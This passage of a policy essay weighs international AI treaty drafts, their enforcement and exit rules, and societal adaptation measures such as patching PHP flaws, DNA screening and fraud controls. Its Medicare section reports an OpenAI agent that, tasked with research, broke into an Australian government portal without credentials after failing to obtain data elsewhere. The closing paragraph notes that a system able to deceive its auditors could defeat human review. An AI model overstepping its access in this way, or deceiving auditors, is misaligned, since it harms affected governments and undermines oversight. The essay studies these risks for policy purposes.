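The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft gives council seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and most decisions need only a majority. That is fairer to third states, but the United States and China could lose votes on their own industries, which would make them less likely to join. An agreement could let a majority tighten a limit but require the consent of both the United States and China to relax it.

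Rules under a framework convention may change too slowly. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol's binding limits took effect only in 2005. Villalobos and Maas would reduce this risk by listing future protocols in the convention, with deadlines for negotiating them. Heim and Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, think regulators may need to revise compute thresholds every couple of months.

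### What happens after a breach?

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, 100,000 H100s could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Anthropic needed to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Inspectors at a declared site should notice a training run like this much sooner, but one at a hidden site could finish before the explanation was due.

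The Executive Council can then order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. If a project seems to be heading for superintelligence, Article XII lets any party sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre as a last resort. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

Article XII also applies to states that never signed. A treaty cannot take away their rights under international law, and the UN Charter recognises self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments would reject the claim that a training run is an armed attack. Scher and colleagues reply that states already act this way, citing the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They add that clear rules would make such attacks less likely to be misused. The parties would still be judging outsiders under rules that those outsiders had no say in.

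They would not work well against the two leaders, either. Each could veto a finding against itself, and an attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. The main deterrent would be the risk that the other leader might start racing again, as in the two-state game. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the member states and list no penalty for a state that refuses to pause a project.

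### How does a party leave?

Finke reviews the exit rules of eight earlier agreements, counting the two ozone treaties as one. None of them set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. The rules mainly cover states that want to leave before then.

| Agreement | Notice required | Has anyone left? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
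| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea in 2003, though many states do not accept its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States, in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | No |
| Ozone treaties, 1985 and 1987 | One year, after the first four years | No |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | Six months | No; it expired in 2009 |
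| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year | No |

Finke gives the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but its Article X sets three.

An AI agreement would need a way to relax its limits once the danger had passed. Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing them by four criteria: whether the condition reflects the real danger (accuracy), whether it leaves each state a plausible way out (preservation of sovereignty), whether everybody can tell when it has been met (verifiability), and whether it has worked before (precedent). Finke ranks them in that order of importance, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

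No option does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it is a poor indicator of danger, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Requiring progress in safety research would track danger more accurately, though experts do not agree on what to measure. Requiring a period without AI accidents would be easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one deliberately.

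Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If the parties had not agreed on them when the five years ended, they could extend the limits by two years or let them lapse. The parties would not have to define safety in advance, but a state that wants the limits to end would have a reason to reject every proposal.

Finke would also let a state leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period is based on the case of an outsider that has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the outsider could start training. Four months is short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile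 of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

The 12 months in the MIRI draft are meant to ensure that leaving does not help a state race, whereas Finke's clause lets a state leave in order to race. Under the MIRI draft, a state that leaves must use that time to remove its large clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable, and other parties can still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence. This would be safer if governments obeyed it, but a state that had decided to leave would have little reason to destroy its own data centres first. Finke's four months' notice is more realistic but gives the other parties much less time to react.

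### Would any government sign?

Leicht, who discussed with Singer what it would take to slow AI development, objects that treaties designed in advance lack political support. The record of 2026 supports this objection, since the American and Chinese governments have not agreed to test a model, let alone to stop training large ones. A finished text cannot give a government a reason to want limits. It may even make limits harder to discuss, if opponents can point to research bans and air strikes and say that every agreement would lead to them.

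Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for an agreement does not exist, but argue that governments could suddenly want one after a disaster or a frightening discovery, and would then need it ready. They also sketch a gradual route. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then add secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems and advance notice of major training runs. Binding limits would follow only after the two countries had tested ways to verify them.

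The US-China incident channel would fit an early stage of this plan. Advance notice of training runs might be a reasonable next request, because neither side would have to stop any training. Work on verification needs to begin before governments agree on limits, since monitoring devices in chips may take years to develop. The drafts are more useful for identifying unsolved problems like this one than as agreements for governments to sign.

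According to Scholefield and colleagues, Klein and Patrick would not wait for a treaty and expect progress to come from non-binding agreements and overlapping institutions, with different states joining different ones. This is roughly what exists already. It is much easier to achieve than a treaty, but it has not yet produced a limit on any model.

Sovereignty is the other main objection. A country that joined the MIRI agreement would have to open its data centres to foreign inspectors and forbid its scientists to study some subjects. If it stayed out, it would lose access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers to control their own citizens. They argue that a race to superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, because it could leave a few people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

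They also point out that intrusive inspection is normal in dangerous industries. The United States, for example, stations two government inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Owners would keep their chips, and military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Finke adds that governments give up more control when they are more afraid. In the 1960s, many accepted an unprecedented level of nuclear inspection because they thought nuclear war was a real possibility.

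These replies address the complaint about intrusive inspections better than the one about unequal rules. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unequal, and under the MIRI draft it would have no vote while the United States and China could veto everyone else's AI development. Fear of AI might persuade India to accept inspectors, but probably not decades of that arrangement.

### Building it together

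Several states could also develop advanced AI jointly instead of restricting one another's development. Scholefield and colleagues describe three such proposals. Miotti and Wasil want an international consortium to develop all models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would define a joint laboratory's work by level of risk instead of amount of computation.

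If nobody else were allowed to train comparable models, a joint laboratory could stop for safety tests without falling behind a rival. It could also share its models with poorer members, which would give them a reason to join. Without that ban, the laboratory would be one more competitor, so joint development needs nearly the same limits and inspections as the MIRI agreement.

A broader agreement also needs to include the United States and China. If every other state pooled its AI computing capacity, together they would have about a tenth of the world total, less than China has alone. Such a project might give its members a good model that no foreign government could switch off, but it would not give them control over frontier AI.

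Finke considers a global project as a possible condition for relaxing limits and sees two drawbacks. States would create an organisation that might become more powerful than any one of them. If the agreement required a particular state to take part, that state could also keep the limits in force by refusing. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from the audits they propose.

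Rivals are already building one expensive technology together. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are constructing ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, though it is more than a decade behind schedule. ITER offers no member a quick military advantage, whereas scientists at a joint AI laboratory would take home methods that their governments could use against the other members. A laboratory for safety tests and defensive tools would be easier to start, because its members would lose much less by sharing the results.

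## What helps once a capability cannot be restricted?

Even if every state joined an agreement on AI, they could not recall a model whose weights were already public or check every laptop that might run it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that enforcing nuclear controls has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium over time, just as a given AI capability needs fewer and fewer chips. Inspectors there would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

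Toner thinks chip controls can still limit who trains frontier models, but not who uses older capabilities. Once a dangerous capability is widely available, governments can do more by making attacks harder to carry out and less harmful when they succeed.

### The adaptation period

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During this period, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability while taking its spread as given. The paper compares this to climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others limit the damage from warming.

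A company worried about fraudulent emails written by AI could make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that criminals have fewer people to write to. It could train staff to recognise suspicious messages and let only a few of them open sensitive files. It could also plant false documents among the real ones, which would make stolen files less useful. These adaptations would all work whichever model the criminals used and whichever country it came from.

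The period before open-weight models catch up is useful only if somebody recognises the capability early. Suppose a leading developer discovers on 1 January that its new model can turn obscure flaws in web-server software into working break-ins, and an open-weight model can do the same by 1 July. Six months is within the range AISI has measured for hacking. The dates in between are illustrative, but the ten weeks allowed for repairs are based on a 2026 case.

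| Date | What has to be finished |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The developer restricts access to the model and warns governments |
| 1 February | Security researchers and the maintainers of widely used software have access |
| 1 March | They have searched the most important programs and reported the flaws privately |
| 10 May | Maintainers have written, tested and published the fixes |
| 1 July | Operators have installed the fixes or disconnected the systems they cannot fix |

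Operators would have 52 days to install the fixes. With a seven-month lag they would have 83 days, but with a four-month lag the open-weight model would arrive before the fixes were ready.

Operators also face an earlier deadline, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Australia's cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*. If he is right, operators in the example would have only until the evening of 10 May.

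### Repairing the software behind most websites

In August 2026 OpenAI and the security company Calif separately reported two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. Attackers could use them to take over a server without a password. Wiz, another security company, later found further ways to exploit the flaws with help from Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The underlying mistakes were decades old, but Wiz said turning them into an attack had been at the edge of what human researchers could do (Information Age, *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026).

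Here the adaptation period partly worked as intended. Defenders with leading models found the flaws, and PHP's developers kept them secret while they prepared a fix. But according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), OpenAI and Calif had reported the flaws on the same day. This suggests that others with similar models could have found them too. Amazon recorded attempts to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the fix came out, and does not know how the attacker learned of them.

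Details leaked on 20 October, and the fix followed the next day. Governments from Australia to Finland took websites offline. The Netherlands suspended DigiD, which its citizens use to log in to government websites. The US National Security Agency and a platform affiliated with China's industry ministry both urged operators to install the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code powering much* (2026).

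Many operators did not install the fix. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) found that about a week later, only 11.2 million of the 43.7 million PHP services that reveal their version were running a repaired one. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported that more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the fix four weeks after its release. The true number of repaired services may be somewhat higher, because some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number. But another 60 million or so services do not reveal their version.

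Old software was a large part of the problem. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reported that nearly 75% of services on the newest version had the fix within a week, but about 24 million services ran versions for which PHP's developers offered no ready-to-install update. For some of these versions, the developers published only repaired source code, which operators have to build and install themselves.

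The damage was smaller than one might expect from these figures. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reported no sign of mass break-ins two weeks after the fix. One security company had found 25 compromised firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, explained that attackers had to adapt the method to each server's set-up. So the difficulty of the attack may have limited the damage more than quick repairs did, and better AI models could make that adaptation easier.

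The team responsible for the fix was also short of staff: the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), they had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not considered it urgent, and they had struggled to fix it without breaking other software. Early access to a model helps such a team only if it also has people to deal with the flaws the model finds. Researchers were on course to find about twice as many software flaws in 2026 as in 2025, which was already a record year.

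### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy pieces of DNA. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. This defence works even if the customer has a model without safeguards, because the model cannot supply the DNA.

Screening DNA orders can fail in at least two ways. A customer can disguise the order or use a supplier that does not screen. In an authorised test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles those on the screening list. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that it had used AI tools to design tens of thousands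 of variants of 72 such proteins, and that screening software missed many of them.

The team told the software's developers before publishing. After the developers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. That is a good result for one round of repairs, but the team worked only on computers, so nobody knows which variants would have been dangerous. The remaining 3% also matter, because an attacker can try several designs.

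Screening also needs a rule that suppliers cannot avoid. After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy. Even unchanged, it would not have bound private buyers or suppliers in countries without any rule.

### Making fraud less profitable

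Models good enough for fraud are already public, so the adaptation period for fraud is over. Banks can still interrupt payments, and platforms can still remove fake accounts. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond to anything unusual, including phishing and card fraud. Banks have long used simpler versions of this idea.

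Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to refund most people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments. The early results are mixed. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted 8% fewer such frauds in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses were 12% higher.

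The rule does not cover card payments or transfers abroad, so it would have helped users of the dating apps Anthropic discovered only if they had paid by British bank transfer. A criminal can also move to a country whose banks check less. British banks can protect their own customers without waiting for that country to act, so fraud controls are easier to start than a shared rule on AI models.

### The Medicare portal

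On 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without an account or password.

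The OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian Medicare web portal read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay in reporting the breach was the more serious failure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that delay from documents released by the Australian government.

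| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

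The planned US-China channel does not include Australia. A similar channel between Washington and Canberra could have shortened the delay by at most its last 38 days, and only if OpenAI had told the US government as soon as it recorded the incident. No federal law required it to. For the first 54 days, neither the company nor the Australian government had noticed the break-in, so neither could have reported it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that investigators would also examine why Australia's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

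In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans to create a regulator that can penalise AI companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It will also consider making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Parliament is due to receive the AI standards in 2027. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which should make them less likely to hide an incident.

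Australia already requires firms to disclose some intrusions within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If the same deadline had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, Australia would have learned of the break-in by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. A deadline would not help anyone notice a break-in sooner, so developers would also need to be required to monitor their agents and keep records.

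OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents and that they would welcome a duty to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Australia has some leverage to enforce such a duty, since both companies have partnerships with large data centres awaiting approval there. A country with a smaller market and no such projects would find it harder to enforce. If the United States and China each required their own developers to warn any affected government, Kenya would be warned without having to negotiate with OpenAI.

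### What two states can supply to everyone

Finding and repairing a software flaw is a best-shot problem, meaning that one team's success is enough for everyone. Once PHP's developers had published their fix, operators in Nairobi could use it as easily as those in New York. But each operator has to install the fix, which requires knowing where the software runs and being able to update it.

| Defence | What one or two states can supply | What each country has to do |
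|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Early access to models, money for maintainers, fixes | Find affected systems, then update or disconnect them |
| DNA screening | Screening software and lists of dangerous sequences | Make local suppliers use them and check their customers |
| Fraud controls | Warnings about known criminal networks | Supervise banks and platforms, and investigate local offenders |
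| Incident reporting | A reporting duty on the companies they host, and a common form | Monitor its own systems and staff a contact point day and night |

The United States and China could provide a lot of help cheaply. Ten more engineers for the PHP Foundation, at $200,000 each, would cost $2 million a year. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage developers to provide defensive AI. The two governments could take these steps without a joint agreement, and their similar advice on PHP shows that they sometimes act in parallel without one.

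An agreement would help more with flaws that a government might prefer to keep secret. Both countries' intelligence services have an interest in flaws they can use for spying, and suspected China-linked hackers used the PHP flaws to breach a network affiliated with the US government. Washington and Beijing could promise that when AI finds flaws in widely used software, they will report them to its maintainers. Neither could check whether the other had withheld any, but everyone would benefit from each flaw they did report.

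The local work depends on more than national wealth. About a week after the PHP fix came out, only 24% of the American services that revealed their version had it, slightly below the 26% worldwide. Australia has a well-regarded cybersecurity agency, yet OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours. Aid for third states should therefore pay for ordinary administration as well as advanced tools. A health ministry needs a list of its servers, somebody authorised to disconnect them, and working backups.

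Some countries could run fewer servers themselves. Many large platforms stayed online during the PHP emergency because a central operator installed the fix quickly. A small state could move its ministries' websites to such a service, though it would then depend more on the company running the service. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience by defining the outcome that matters and then choosing indicators for it. For server repairs, the share of critical systems updated within a day would be a more useful indicator than the number of officials who had attended a course.

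### When defences take too long

Critics can fairly object that societies adapt much more slowly than AI spreads. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Adaptation is also expensive, because a country has to protect many targets while an attacker needs only one. Toner concedes that the adaptation period may be too short, or the work too difficult, to prevent enormous damage. A new technique could make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave defenders almost no time.

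The objection is strongest for biology, since nobody can immunise a population overnight. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but longer than the current lag in hacking. At the end of 2022, only about a quarter of people in low-income countries had received a dose. A country can partly prepare for an unknown disease, for example by stockpiling masks and running laboratories that detect unusual outbreaks, but these measures would limit an epidemic rather than prevent one.

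Restriction and resilience can each make up for some of the other's weakness. Suppose a country needs 12 months to protect its hospitals against a new kind of cyberattack, but open-weight models will be able to carry it out in six, leaving the hospitals exposed for six months. If developers delayed publishing the weights by three months and the hospitals finished three months early, there would be no period of exposure. Either measure alone would leave the hospitals exposed for three months.

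Resilience allows governments to use milder restrictions. If hospitals can keep working during an attack, a leaked model is less of an emergency, and governments have less reason to monitor every computer that might run it. Toner supports limited delays to access but opposes trying to deny it indefinitely. Restrictions on the most dangerous biological capabilities would have to last longer, and would probably work better on DNA and laboratory materials than on models that anyone can copy.

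Toner does not extend this argument to AI systems that escape human control. People have long adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues suggest precautions such as requiring a person to approve high-stakes decisions and auditing those decisions before anyone acts on them. These precautions may contain an unreliable system, but a system able to deceive its auditors could defeat them. Stronger defences would therefore not remove the case for limits on frontier development.
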